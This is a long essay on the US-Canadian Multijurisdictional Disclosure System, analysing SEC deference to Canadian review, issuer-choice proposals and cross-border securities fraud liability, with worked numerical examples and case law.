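Under the old procedure, a Canadian company could offer its shareholders new shares worth up to 25 percent of its existing equity by sending them a short circular instead of a full prospectus, once Canadian staff had reviewed the circular. Companies found the review slow and expensive, so few used the procedure. The regulators then abolished the review for these offerings and raised the limit to 100 percent of the outstanding shares. They also required companies to state in the circular that they had disclosed every material fact about themselves, and extended to these offerings a right to sue that Canadian law gives people who buy shares on the market.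 These changes replaced review before the sale with liability after it, the exchange that critics of the MJDS oppose.

In *Use of Form F-7 for Canadian Rights Offerings under National Instrument 45-106* (2017), the law firms Cassels Brock & Blackwell and Latham & Watkins told the SEC that more than 25 Canadian companies had used Canada's new procedure and that none had extended its offer to US shareholders on a registered basis. They blamed uncertainty over whether companies could still use Form F-7, the MJDS form for rights offerings. The firms were arguing for access, but an article on JD Supra gives a similar account and adds that SEC staff had said informally that they were not yet comfortable enough with the Canadian change to give any assurance.

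Exclusion can be expensive. Suppose the mining company has 10 million shares worth $20 each and offers its shareholders 10 million more at $10. If they buy them all, the company is worth its original $200 million plus $100 million in new cash, spread over 20 million shares:

($200 million + $100 million) ÷ 20 million = $15 a share

A shareholder with one $20 share who takes up the offer pays $10 for a second and then holds two worth $30 in total, so they lose nothing. If an American is shut out and gets no payment for the rights, each of their shares falls from $20 to $15 and their stake in the company halves. That loss is certain, whereas an unreviewed circular does harm only if it is wrong.

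Cassels Brock & Blackwell and Latham & Watkins argued that the SEC had already let Canada decide whether to review these offerings. The first draft of Form F-7 included the Canadian limit of 25 percent, which the SEC later dropped. The draft also made a registration effective only when the SEC received notice that the securities could lawfully be sold in Canada. The final version made it effective on filing, and the firms read this change as recognition that the document might go unreviewed.

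SEC staff accepted the request on February 1, 2017, almost 14 months after the Canadian change. Their reply, published under the same title, is a no-action letter, in which staff say they do not object to a proposed course of action on the facts described to them. Staff did not ask for any review to replace the one Canada had dropped. According to the JD Supra article, the law firms had first acknowledged that a company using the form would have to make sure its documents satisfied US liability law. The firms suggested that it could do so by adding a short description of its business, risks and results.

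The SEC's staff thus responded to reduced foreign review by relying more on liability. That works only if fear of lawsuits leads companies to add missing information, and the record of earlier rights offerings is discouraging. Greene and colleagues observe that many companies filed their circulars under Form F-7 with little or no change from the usual Canadian style, even though those circulars typically contained very little information about the company and lawyers worried about US liability.

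Canadian regulators kept watch on the new procedure. In January 2017, less than three weeks before the SEC's reply, staff from five provinces published *Multilateral CSA Staff Notice 45-322* (2017), which raised concerns about how some companies were structuring their offers. Mondaq's *Rights Offerings Increase in Popularity* describes a further notice in April, after the regulators had examined offerings made under the new rules. They found three areas in which companies could improve. In one, some companies had not properly disclosed their relationship with investors who promise to buy any shares that existing holders leave. A reviewer could have asked about this before the sale. But these were weaknesses in disclosure rather than frauds, and the regulators found them within about 16 months.

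Canada's provincial securities regulators plan further changes to the documents that Canadian companies file with the SEC on Form 40-F. *CSA provides update on proposed amendments to continuous disclosure requirements* (2026), a notice from their umbrella body, the Canadian Securities Administrators, describes a plan to simplify the annual information form and management's discussion of results and to combine them with the accounts in a single document. The regulators expect to publish final rules in early 2027 and to give companies about nine months to adapt. The new requirements will shape what Americans receive, even though no US body will have voted on them. In July 2026 the regulators also began a wider consultation, which Bennett Jones' *CSA Publishes Sweeping Consultation on Modernizing the Regulation of Public Companies* (2026) calls the broadest review of this framework in over a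 decade.

### Attempts to reopen the arrangement

The SEC came closest to withdrawing its deference in its abandoned 1998 reforms, the "Aircraft Carrier Release". Opponents, including the Canadian investment dealers' association and a committee of the New York State Bar Association, argued that ending the MJDS would raise the cost of disclosure, bring back administrative obstacles and leave Americans with fewer Canadian securities to buy.

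The question came up again in the SEC's 2025 concept release, though mainly in relation to other countries. The SEC worried that many foreign companies now come from places with light disclosure rules and trade almost entirely in the United States. It asked whether to limit the benefits of foreign private issuer status to companies from countries whose regulation it had assessed as strong enough. Its possible criteria included audited annual reports, liability for misstatements, effective enforcement and regular reviews of public filings by the home regulator. Under the last criterion, the host could do without its own reviews only if the home regulator carried them out.

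The SEC acknowledges in the release that its staff would have to understand foreign law, get help from foreign officials and keep checking for changes. It also acknowledges that staff might respond slowly when a country relaxed its rules, and that withdrawing approval could badly disrupt the companies that depended on it. The SEC asked how often it should reassess each country and how it should handle the delay between a foreign change and its own response. The 14 months after Canada's change to rights offerings are an example of that delay, even with a regulator the SEC knows well.

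In the release, the SEC also asked whether it should create more systems of mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's rules, and whether the MJDS would be a good model. It said it was not seeking comment on changes to the MJDS itself, but it asked whether the system had caused any problems for investor protection or for companies raising money. The SEC had left Canadian MJDS companies out of its staff's main analysis because it had compared the two countries' rules before adopting the system in 1991, and it said it had monitored changes in law and policy since then.

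Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime* reports that the SEC largely left foreign private issuers out of its May 2026 reforms because it wanted to finish reviewing who qualifies as one first. A narrower definition could make some Canadian companies ineligible for the MJDS even if the SEC never amended the system.

### The defenders' reply

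Defenders of the MJDS answer that the drawbacks of a second review would outweigh its benefits, mainly because of the delay. The SEC would not have needed many extra staff in the early years. *Recent Developments in International Securities Regulation* (Wolff 1995) reports that 50 Canadian companies filed 70 registration statements under the system between July 1991 and December 1993, or about 28 a year, covering more than $11 billion of securities. But Greene and colleagues describe the near-elimination of SEC review as one of the most important features of the MJDS, because it solved the problem of coordinating a fast Canadian review with a much slower American one.

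Timing matters most in a "bought deal", a common Canadian method in which underwriters commit to buy a whole issue before the company files a prospectus. Canadian law lets them ask investors whether they are interested during the four business days before that filing, while US law forbids public offers until the company has filed a registration statement. Companies that want American buyers from the start therefore file in both countries on the day they sign the deal or the next morning. If the SEC delayed the registration to review it, the underwriters would bear the risk of a falling price while they waited, and many would probably sell only in Canada.

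State regulation provides some evidence of this effect. Companies listed on major US exchanges are exempt from most state registration rules, but an unlisted Canadian company may have to register a rights offering with individual states. Some states conduct "merit review", in which officials judge the offer itself as well as the disclosure. Although this review protects shareholders in those states, Greene and colleagues say it can delay an offering or make it impossible to extend the offering to them.

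Defenders can also point out that the SEC does not read every American prospectus before a sale. Large domestic companies can use automatic shelf registrations, which take effect on filing without SEC review, and the May 2026 proposals would let more companies use them. It would be odd to waive prior review for these American companies but require it for a Canadian company that its home regulator has already examined.

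The reply is weaker where the host has added requirements. The SEC seems to have recognized this when it kept its own shelf rules out of the MJDS. Greene and colleagues explain that applying those rules would have left Canadian officials to evaluate documents prepared under American rules. The reconciliation requirement created a similar problem, and the 1996 check showed the result. A host can reasonably trust a foreign regulator to enforce its own rules, but the host has to check any extra requirements itself. The SEC now comes close to doing so, because most of the American additions are in the annual report, which its staff must review at least every three years.

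## The view that the home country's liability should be enough

Some companies and legal scholars make the opposite objection to the MJDS, that the United States kept too much control. In their view, the United States has recognized only half of the Canadian system, because it does not accept Canadian law and courts as enough protection against a false prospectus.

Keeping domestic fraud liability costs companies money. Underwriters still want American lawyers to check a Canadian prospectus. If the share price later collapses, investors can sue in both countries over the same statement, and the company must defend itself under two laws with different tests for liability and different limits on damages.

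In 1991 Breeden hoped for eventual "mutual recognition of the entire disclosure systems" of the two countries, but he wanted American fraud law to stay in force. An article published that spring by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, went further and proposed that the rules of the market most closely connected to a sale should govern new issues of securities. Other countries would give effect to those rules instead of also applying their own.

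### What companies asked for in 1989

*Taking That First Step* (Goggins, 1990) reviewed the comment letters on the SEC's first MJDS proposal and found them overwhelmingly favorable. Few companies asked the SEC to give up its fraud law altogether, but several letters requested a "safe harbor" from civil liability, which would have barred suits under US law against Canadian companies that had fully complied with the new system. The Toronto Stock Exchange, the New York bar association and two large Canadian companies, Inco and Northern Telecom, were among those requesting it.

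They feared suits over missing items that only American rules required. Goggins thought such suits would defeat the purpose of the system and made the safe harbor the article's first recommendation. At the other extreme, the Financial Analysts Federation opposed the whole plan. It wanted Canadian companies to meet every US requirement and called anything less a "significant disservice to U.S. investors".

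The SEC did not grant the safe harbor, though it met part of the concern by treating Canadian requirements as its own. The safe harbor was a more modest proposal than relying on home-country liability alone, because it would not have protected a company that broke Canadian rules by inventing an ore reserve. The scholars who took up the question later in the decade wanted to replace the host country's fraud law entirely.

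### One law for each company

The boldest proposal came from Romano (1998), a Yale law professor, in *Empowering Investors*. Under this plan, often called issuer choice, each company would choose one government's securities law, covering both disclosure and fraud, to govern all trading in its shares, wherever it took place. A Canadian company could sell shares in New York under Canadian law alone, and US fraud law would apply only if the company chose it. Romano noted that this went beyond the MJDS.

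Romano's plan did not cover the regulation of brokers. Securities law protects the investors who own a company, so they have a reason to choose good rules, but a brokerage's owners are not its customers and might prefer rules that favor the firm. A company choosing its law would also have to tell buyers at the time of purchase which law applied, and it could not switch without a shareholder vote.

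Romano expected share prices to discourage companies from choosing a law that is lenient on fraud, because informed investors would pay less for their shares or refuse to buy them. Institutions such as pension funds held half of all US shares in 1995, and Romano argued that their trading sets prices that less informed buyers can rely on.

The Ontario mining company shows how this would work. It sells 5 million shares at $20, and a serious misstatement would cost buyers $8 a share. Say that investors put the chance of one at 2 percent, and expect to recover half of their loss under American law but only a quarter under Canadian law. The losses they expect to bear themselves are:

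American law: 2% × $4 = 8 cents a share

Canadian law: 2% × $6 = 12 cents a share

Buyers will therefore pay 4 cents less per share under Canadian law, which costs the company $200,000. The company will choose Canadian law only if that saves it more than $200,000 in expected damages, lawyers' fees and insurance. Weaker liability might also make misstatements more common. If the chance of one rises to 3 percent, the expected loss under Canadian law becomes 18 cents per share, and the company receives $500,000 less for its shares.

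The outcome depends on whether investors can estimate these numbers. Romano cited studies in which bond buyers paid more for bonds with stronger protections and share prices rose when American companies moved their legal home to another state. Some European companies had also listed in London and accepted stricter disclosure rules than they faced at home. This evidence makes it plausible that markets price legal terms, but none of it measures what buyers would pay to keep a particular country's fraud law.

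Choi and Guzman reached a similar conclusion in *Portable Reciprocity* (1998). They had earlier argued that the country where a sale takes place should regulate it. Under portable reciprocity, a company instead chooses among the laws of the participating countries, and the chosen law, including its liability rules, follows its securities across borders. Choi defended the plan in *Promoting Issuer Choice in Securities Regulation* (2001) by comparing it with the likely alternative of several national regulators each acting alone. Those regulators may fail to coordinate, react slowly to market changes or favor domestic interest groups.

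In *Assessing Regulatory Responses to Securities Market Globalization*, Choi contrasts issuer choice, which lets a company choose a law other than its home country's, with a rule that puts every company under its home country's law. Fox (1997), in *Securities Disclosure in a Globalizing Market*, favored a home-country rule for disclosure. Fox feared that free choice would start a race to the bottom, because companies dislike publishing facts that help their competitors and stock exchanges would lobby for lax rules to attract listings. A rule based on nationality would limit the race, because moving a business abroad costs much more than changing its legal paperwork.

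Romano rejected this prediction but expected the two plans to have much the same result for foreign companies. Courts in many countries might not recognize a company's choice of a third country's law, so in practice a Canadian company would probably have to choose between Canadian and American law, and many would choose Canadian law.

American buyers would then face the expense of suing abroad. Romano suggested that companies could promise in their sale documents to let American courts hear claims under the foreign law. Investors would keep class actions, broad access to the company's records and lawyers who are paid only if they win. But judges in New York would interpret Canadian statutes, so Canada would lose some control over its own law. Romano would have left each company to weigh that drawback, since buyers could adjust the price they paid.

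Arbitration is another possibility. *Capital Market Regulation in Developing Countries* (Guzman, 1999) combined the choice of law with private international arbitration, mainly to help countries whose courts investors do not trust. Romano noted that nearly all countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, but no worldwide treaty covers court judgments. Arbitration would therefore help investors collect money from a company whose assets are abroad, a problem the MJDS leaves unsolved. But most investors' individual losses are too small to justify a case, so an arbitration clause would need to allow group claims.

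No country has adopted issuer choice. Even the "mutual recognition" that the SEC pursued a decade later required foreign firms to submit to its antifraud jurisdiction, as *Talking the Talk, or Walking the Walk?* (2008) describes.

### What Ontario law gives traders

The case for relying on the home country is stronger if its fraud law is good. Ontario's is now better for investors in some respects than the main American rule. Since the end of 2005, Part XXIII.1 of the Ontario Securities Act has given people who trade on the market a right to sue over a company's false statements. The table compares it with Rule 10b-5, the closest American equivalent.

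| Question | Ontario, Part XXIII.1 | United States, Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Must traders show that they relied on the statement? | No | Yes, but courts presume it if the shares trade in an efficient market, unless the company disproves it |
| What must they prove about state of mind? | Nothing for core documents; usually knowledge, deliberate avoidance of knowledge or gross misconduct for other statements | Scienter |
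| Do they need the court's permission to sue? | Yes; they must show good faith and a reasonable possibility of winning at trial | No, but their complaint must give facts that strongly suggest scienter |
| Is there a cap on the company's damages? | Yes, the greater of 5 percent of its market value and C$1 million | None based on the company's size |

Core documents include prospectuses, annual information forms, financial statements and management's discussion of results. A company can escape liability for an error in one of them by proving that it investigated reasonably and had no good reason to suspect the error. According to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, Ontario also differs in letting investors sue if a company fails to announce a material change promptly, even when its silence did not make any earlier statement misleading.

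Requiring permission to sue screens out weak cases early. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada considered the same test in Quebec's statute and held that investors must offer a plausible analysis of the law and some credible evidence. The loser in an Ontario case also normally pays part of the winner's legal costs, which makes a speculative suit riskier than in the United States.

The cap limits the damages from a successful case. Ontario law measures the company's market value over the ten trading days before the misstatement. The C$1 million figure matters only for companies worth less than C$20 million, because 5 percent of any larger company's value is more than that. Directors and officers have lower caps, which they lose if they knew of the misstatement, but the company keeps its cap even then. One reason for protecting the company is that its current shareholders ultimately bear the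 damages, and many of them had no part in the deception.

Imagine that a Canadian company worth $1 billion publishes a false annual report and that traders lose $120 million when the truth comes out. The most the company can owe them under the Ontario statute is:

5% × $1 billion = $50 million

If every claim succeeds, the cap limits traders to about 42 cents for each dollar they lost. Rule 10b-5 has no such cap, so traders it covers could in principle recover their full losses.

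Now say $80 million of the losses fell on people who bought in Toronto and $40 million on people who bought in New York. If the company knew the report was false, the Toronto buyers can recover up to $50 million under Ontario law and the New York buyers up to $40 million under Rule 10b-5, for a total of $90 million. If the United States dropped its liability, both groups would share the $50 million, and the New York buyers' part would fall to about $16.7 million.

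If the company was merely careless, however, the New York buyers would recover nothing under Rule 10b-5 but could still recover $16.7 million under the Ontario statute, provided an Ontario court heard their claims. Someone who fears deliberate fraud at a large company therefore has reason to prefer American law, but might do better in Ontario if careless reporting is the greater worry.

### How *Morrison* divides the claims

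American courts have already limited the overlap between the two systems. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, alleging that the bank's mortgage business in Florida had inflated the value of its assets. Until then, lower courts had considered whether important parts of a fraud took place in the United States or whether the fraud had serious effects there. The Supreme Court replaced that approach with the current test, under which Rule 10b-5 applies only to securities listed in the United States or bought or sold there. Guseva (2017) explains that the decision moved the inquiry from the fraud to the purchase or sale.

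Many Canadian companies list the same shares in Toronto and New York. In a 2014 case about the Swiss bank UBS, a federal appeals court in New York held that a New York listing alone does not bring Toronto purchases under US law. The $80 million of losses in Toronto would therefore normally fall outside Rule 10b-5. *Morrison* matters less when the government sues, because a month after that decision Congress passed a law meant to let the SEC and prosecutors pursue foreign transactions if significant steps in the fraud took place in the United States or the fraud had substantial and foreseeable effects there.

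*Morrison* gives investors something like the choice that Romano wanted to give companies. Someone who can buy the same share on either exchange chooses a fraud law by choosing where to buy. A proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) would make "investor choice" the starting point for thinking about international securities law, since investors can now reach markets and companies almost anywhere. Few people who buy through a broker are likely to think about which country's courts would hear their claim, though a pension fund might.

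### When both countries' courts have a case

In both countries, a company can still face class actions, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. One reason is that Ontario's statute covers more trades than a rule like the one in *Morrison* would. It applies to any publicly traded company with a real and substantial connection to Ontario. In *Abdula v. Canadian Solar* (2012), the Ontario Court of Appeal held that the statute could apply to a company whose shares traded only on the American exchange NASDAQ. So an investor who bought in New York may belong to both an American class and a Canadian one.

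Courts have dealt with this case by case. In *Silver v. IMAX*, a suit over the cinema company's published accounts, an Ontario judge in 2009 certified a worldwide class that included people who had bought on NASDAQ. Investors had also sued in New York, and that case settled for $12 million on the condition that the Ontario court remove the people covered by the settlement from the Canadian class. The Ontario judge agreed in 2013, but first had to consider whether the settlement was fair to those investors, since their Canadian claims might have been worth more.

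Ontario courts can also decline to hear a claim. In *Kaynes v. BP* (2014), a Canadian who had bought BP shares in New York sued in Ontario. The Court of Appeal found that it had jurisdiction but paused the claim, reasoning that the courts of the country where the shares traded were better placed to hear it. The court lifted the pause in 2016, once it became clear that the American proceedings would not deal with the claim.

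These decisions reduce the risk that a company pays twice for one loss, but it still has to defend two cases. Its lawyers must avoid arguments that help in one country but hurt in the other, and a settlement may need approval from judges in both. Ontario deducts from its cap any damages the company pays under similar laws elsewhere in Canada, but not damages it pays in the United States. The company in the example could therefore pay the full $50 million in Ontario and another $40 million in New York.

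### Why home-country liability would have left a gap

Supporters of the MJDS can answer that Canada did not have an adequate replacement for American fraud law in 1991. Simmonds observed in the *Ottawa Law Review* that Ontario's Securities Act of 1978 gave express rights to people who bought new issues or received takeover bids, but not to those who traded on the market. Someone who bought a Canadian company's shares from another investor after a false annual report would have had to sue under judge-made law, which normally required each investor to prove that they had relied on the false statement.

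Having to prove reliance was a serious obstacle for large groups of investors. After the Canadian mining company Bre-X collapsed in 1997 because its huge gold deposit turned out not to exist, an Ontario judge refused to let investors presume reliance from the market price, as American courts allow. Investors with small losses could seldom afford to prove reliance individually.

A committee of the Toronto Stock Exchange recommended the new statute in the 1990s, and Canadian regulators published a first draft in 1998. The investment dealers' association opposed it. According to The Northern Miner's *Disclosure in the marketplace*, the association's corporate finance committee blamed poor disclosure on weak enforcement and thought regulators should improve their standards and enforce them better before anyone created new penalties. If the United States had given up its own liability when the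 MJDS began, American traders would have waited more than 14 years for a comparable right to sue in Ontario.

This reply has been much weaker since 2005, but it still shows the risk of relying on another country's remedies, which the host country cannot improve if they turn out to be weak. The cap remains an example. Ontario's legislature decided how to divide losses between a company's shareholders and the people the company misled, and American voters had no say in that decision.

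A home regulator may also have less reason to protect foreign buyers. If Ontario punishes a local company for deceiving Americans, much of the cost falls on shareholders and employees in Canada, while most of the benefit goes to people abroad. Romano answered that if a single law covered all of a company's investors, the home country would have no room to favor local ones, so foreigners would get the same protection. That works best when many of the investors live in the home country. Canadian Solar's shares traded only in the United States, so a lax regulator at home would have had few local investors to answer to. Even when foreigners have an equal right to sue, officials can still spend their limited time on the cases that matter most to local investors.

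## When a document that follows foreign rules counts as misleading

Under the MJDS, Canadian rules determine what a Canadian company must put in its prospectus, and American law determines whether the prospectus misled an American buyer. These two parts of the system are easy to reconcile when the company invents a fact, but harder when it omits something that Canadian rules do not require. An American court might then hold the company liable for an omission that the United States had agreed to accept. If courts did this often, Canadian companies would in effect have to follow the SEC's disclosure rules again, but if courts never did it, a company could mislead American buyers as long as it disclosed everything Canadian rules require.

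### False statements, half-truths and pure omissions

A false statement gets a fact wrong. A half-truth is accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out, and a pure omission is complete silence on a subject. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court illustrated the last two with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling the parents nothing about it is a pure omission, while telling them only about having had dessert is a half-truth.

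Macquarie had a subsidiary that stored heavy fuel oil and other liquids. An international shipping rule was about to cut the sulfur allowed in ships' fuel, which threatened demand for the oil. SEC rules require managers to discuss known trends and uncertainties that could affect a company's results. Investors argued that Macquarie had broken this requirement by not mentioning the shipping rule. They sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of facts needed to keep a company's statements from being misleading.

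The Court held unanimously that pure omissions fall outside this language. As an article on Mondaq explains, a court must identify something the company actually said before deciding whether missing facts made it misleading, even if another rule required the company to disclose those facts. Investors can still rely on a breach of a disclosure rule if the omission made a statement a half-truth, and the SEC can still enforce its own rules. The Court did not decide whether the other parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices, extend to pure omissions.

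The Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11. Section 11 covers false statements and half-truths, but also the omission of a material fact "required to be stated" in the registration statement. A company can therefore be liable under section 11 for saying nothing if a rule required it to speak.

Ontario's statute for people who trade on the market uses similar language. The Mondaq article cites *Dugal v. Manulife Financial* (2013) as a case in which an Ontario court recognized liability for omitting a required material fact. If a Canadian company's annual report omits such a fact without making any other statement misleading, traders may have a claim in Ontario but not under Rule 10b-5(b).

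### Whose rules decide what is "required"

The SEC's ordinary forms and rules list what an American company's registration statement must contain, but an MJDS company follows the Canadian list instead. The SEC's Form F-10 requires it to use the entire Canadian offering document, and the SEC's accounting manual treats home-country standards as the source of its disclosure requirements. Since the SEC chose in 1991 to treat those requirements as its own, "required to be stated" in section 11 should mean required by Canadian rules or by the short list of American additions in the form.

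The SEC's release in the Federal Register (1991) applies this approach to financial statements. Canadian rules, rather than SEC rules, determine which statements an MJDS filing must contain. If they require two years of statements, a buyer has no section 11 claim merely because most other foreign companies must provide three. But if the company provides only one year, it has left out something the American form required, because the form requires what the Canadian rule does.

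The company must also use the entire Canadian document, except for passages that apply only to Canadian buyers and would not be material to Americans. Suppose the Toronto version of a prospectus describes a lawsuit over the ownership of a mine and the New York version leaves it out. The company cannot defend the shorter version by pointing to Canadian rules, because the form required it to deliver the whole document.

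Canada's standard of full, true and plain disclosure of all material facts also covers facts outside its list of headings. A company that omits a fact likely to move its share price has usually broken that standard, and section 11 can apply to the omission. A company may therefore lawfully omit fewer important facts in Canada than a comparison of the two countries' headings would suggest.

The two countries define "material" differently, so some gap remains. The B.C. Securities Commission's *Guide for Use of the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System by Canadian Issuers* (2001) compares the definitions. In the United States, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important when deciding whether to buy. In Ontario, a fact is material if it significantly affects the market price or value of the securities, or would reasonably be expected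 to do so.

Suppose a site manager at the mining company paid a small bribe to a local official. The bribe may be too small to move the share price, but a reasonable investor might still want to know about it. It could therefore be material in New York but not in Toronto. Such cases may be uncommon, since the guide notes that Ontario's courts and securities commission had looked to American decisions when judging whether facts were material.

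### The instructions that keep American rules in force

General Instruction II.C of Form F-10 only applies Rule 408, the SEC's rule against half-truths in required statements. Rule 408 does not require a company to cover every subject that an American investor might consider important. Greene and colleagues read the instruction too broadly when they cite it to support their claim that an MJDS prospectus must include all information that is material under US securities law.

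A note in the Federal Register release describes the duty in the same limited terms. The B.C. Securities Commission describes it more broadly, telling companies that their MJDS documents must meet American standards of materiality. This can be reconciled with the narrow reading, because the American test still determines whether a missing fact was important enough to make a statement misleading. Companies can safely follow the advice from Greene and colleagues, but II.C does not by itself create the duty they describe. A duty to disclose all material facts comes from Canadian law and uses Canada's definition of "material".

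Rule 408 applies only because the SEC named it in Instruction II.C. The rule belongs to Regulation C, which covers how to prepare and file registration statements, and under Instruction II.B, Regulation C does not apply except for rules that the form specifically mentions. Half-truths in a prospectus would be unlawful even without Instruction II.C, because section 11 forbids them directly. But the instruction also makes them a breach of the filing rules, which gives SEC staff a simpler ground for demanding a correction.

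The two provisions also differ slightly in scope. Rule 408 covers the "required statements", while section 11 covers every statement in the registration statement. If a company adds a table of summary results because American buyers expect one, and the table misleads by omission, section 11 applies even though no rule required the table.

For annual reports, Rule 12b-20 imposes the same duty as Rule 408. Instruction D(5) of the SEC's current *Form 40-F* expressly applies Rule 12b-20 to companies using the form, and Instruction D(1) omits it from the list of rules that do not apply. The 1991 release could mislead a reader on this point, because it states that Regulation 12B, which includes Rule 12b-20, does not apply to those companies.

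The same form requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual report. Each must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. They do not certify that it covers every subject on a list. The officers therefore certify, under an American standard, a report that mostly follows Canadian disclosure rules.

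The SEC foresaw one case in which following Canadian rules could produce a half-truth. When the system began, Canadian auditors left serious doubts about a company's survival out of their audit reports if the notes to the accounts already disclosed them. American auditors added a paragraph about such doubts. An American reader could therefore take an ordinary Canadian audit report as a sign that the auditor had no such concern. Form F-10 directs accountants to consider the Canadian guidance on this conflict. If the guidance calls for extra comments to American readers and the prospectus lacks them, the company must include them with the warnings on the prospectus cover.

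### How far following Canadian rules protects a company

A company that follows Canadian rules has a good defense against one kind of claim, that its prospectus lacks an item that only the SEC's ordinary forms require. Section 19(a) of the Securities Act protects people from liability for anything they do or omit in good faith in conformity with an SEC rule. Because the SEC built Canadian requirements into its own forms, a company that follows them can argue that it has conformed to the SEC's rules.

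That argument fails for a half-truth, because Rule 408 is also an SEC rule, and a company that leaves out a fact needed to keep its prospectus from being misleading has not conformed to it. This limit explains why companies had asked for the broader safe harbor that the SEC did not grant.

American courts had already faced a similar question about accounting standards. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), prosecutors charged accountants over a note in a company's accounts that concealed how its president borrowed its money. Eight expert witnesses testified that the note met professional standards. The appeals court upheld the convictions, agreeing with the trial judge that meeting those standards was persuasive but not conclusive evidence that the accountants had acted in good faith and that the accounts were not misleading. In much the same way, following foreign disclosure rules helps a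 company's defense but does not rule out liability.

Compliance with foreign rules can help defendants as evidence. It may show that managers did not intend to deceive anyone, which matters under Rule 10b-5. Directors and underwriters can use it to support a due diligence defense under section 11. Compliance also affects what a reader could reasonably infer from silence. The cover of every SEC Form F-10 prospectus warns that Canadian disclosure requirements differ from American ones. A buyer who has seen this warning cannot easily claim to have assumed that the company had nothing to report under an American heading just because the heading was missing.

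The B.C. Securities Commission's guide gives an example of American law being stricter than the home country's law. In 2001, a company offering new shares to its existing shareholders could use a Canadian rights offering circular in the United States under Form F-7. If the circular misled by leaving out a material fact, shareholders might have a statutory claim in the United States, but they had none in Canada. Canada's 2015 changes to rights offerings narrowed this difference.

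Companies can reasonably object to the rule on half-truths. A plaintiff who cannot sue over the omission of an item required by American rules can search a long prospectus for a related sentence that the omission might have made misleading. A company's general description of its environmental policy, for example, might expose it to a lawsuit over pollution figures that Canadian rules did not require. Courts limit this risk by rejecting claims based on vague praise that no reasonable investor would rely on. They also require plaintiffs to identify the statement and explain why the missing fact made it misleading.

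Some uncertainty remains despite these limits, but the American lawyers who read a Canadian prospectus need to check whether each statement gives a fair impression without the facts the company left out. That is a narrower task than rewriting the prospectus to fit the SEC's headings, and the company can often fix a problem by adding or deleting a sentence.

### Opinions and forecasts

Many statements in a prospectus are opinions, and the Supreme Court explained how section 11 applies to them in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors argued that the statement was false because the contracts were illegal.

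The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A speaker can still be liable for stating an opinion they do not hold or for supporting an opinion with a false fact. An honest opinion can also mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor assumes that a company's opinion rests on some appropriate basis. Section 11 applies if the company leaves out material facts about what it knew or how it had looked into the matter, and those facts conflict with what the investor would take from the opinion.

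One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful while knowing that the federal government has taken the opposite view. The Court added that a company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. Investors read an opinion in light of industry customs and the surrounding text, including hedges and disclaimers. Canadian practice could be relevant if American investors in a Canadian company understood it.

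Several appeals courts have since applied the same approach to Rule 10b-5. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug company had expressed optimism about winning American approval for a multiple sclerosis treatment without revealing that regulators had raised concerns about the design of its trials. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the investors' claims, partly because sophisticated investors would expect a company and its regulator to exchange such views during a review. Omitting a regulator's criticism therefore does not always make an optimistic statement misleading.

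Forecasts have further protection under a 1995 statute, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. In a private lawsuit, a company is generally not liable for a forecast if it labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ. It is also protected if the plaintiff fails to prove that the company knew the forecast was false or misleading. This safe harbor covers companies, including foreign ones, that are already subject to the SEC's reporting requirements, so an MJDS company that files annual reports on Form 40-F can use it.

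A Canadian company selling securities in the United States for the first time generally cannot use the safe harbor for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, because it is not yet subject to SEC reporting requirements. The safe harbor also excludes forecasts in initial public offerings and in financial statements prepared under generally accepted accounting principles, and it does not apply to cases brought by the SEC.

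First-time sellers can instead rely on an older SEC safe harbor in Rules 175 and 3b-6. These rules protect a forecast in a filed document unless someone shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or did not make it in good faith. According to the Federal Register release, the SEC amended both rules in 1991 to cover the MJDS forms.

### Testing the rules on a mining prospectus

Suppose the Ontario mining company already files annual reports with the SEC and now sells shares on Form F-10 to pay for a second mine in Ontario. It also owns a small quarry in Nevada. Its prospectus follows the Canadian headings, none of which covers letters from regulators or American safety citations. Consider three possible faults, each on its own:

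- (a) The prospectus states that the company holds a water permit for the new mine. The province has not yet granted it.
- (b) The prospectus calls permitting "on track". It omits a letter in which the provincial regulator warned that it would probably reject the company's plan for storing mine waste.
- (c) The prospectus doesn't mention that American inspectors have cited the quarry for safety violations.

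| Fault | Likely result under section 11 | Likely result under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) False permit status | The company is liable if the permit is material | The company is liable only if buyers also prove scienter |
| (b) "On track" without the warning | The company is probably liable if the warning was serious | The company is probably liable if those responsible for the statement knew of the warning |
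| (c) Silence about the citations | The company is probably not liable | The company is not liable for silence alone |

In case (a), the Canadian headings make no difference, because no Canadian rule allows a company to claim a permit it does not have. If a manager honestly misread a letter from the province as approving the permit, the company would still be liable under section 11, but a claim under Rule 10b-5 would fail unless the misreading was reckless. The company's best argument would be that the permit was not material. That argument might succeed if the permit was a formality due the following week, but it would fail if the mine could not open without the permit and the province had serious doubts.

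In case (b), the letter makes "on track" misleading whether a court reads the phrase as a description of the application's current state or as an opinion. Under *Omnicare*, the opinion would be misleading because investors would assume that the regulator had not just told the company to expect a rejection. The company would have a better defense if the letter had only asked routine questions about the waste plan, as in *Sanofi*, or if the prospectus had described the regulator's objections a few pages later.

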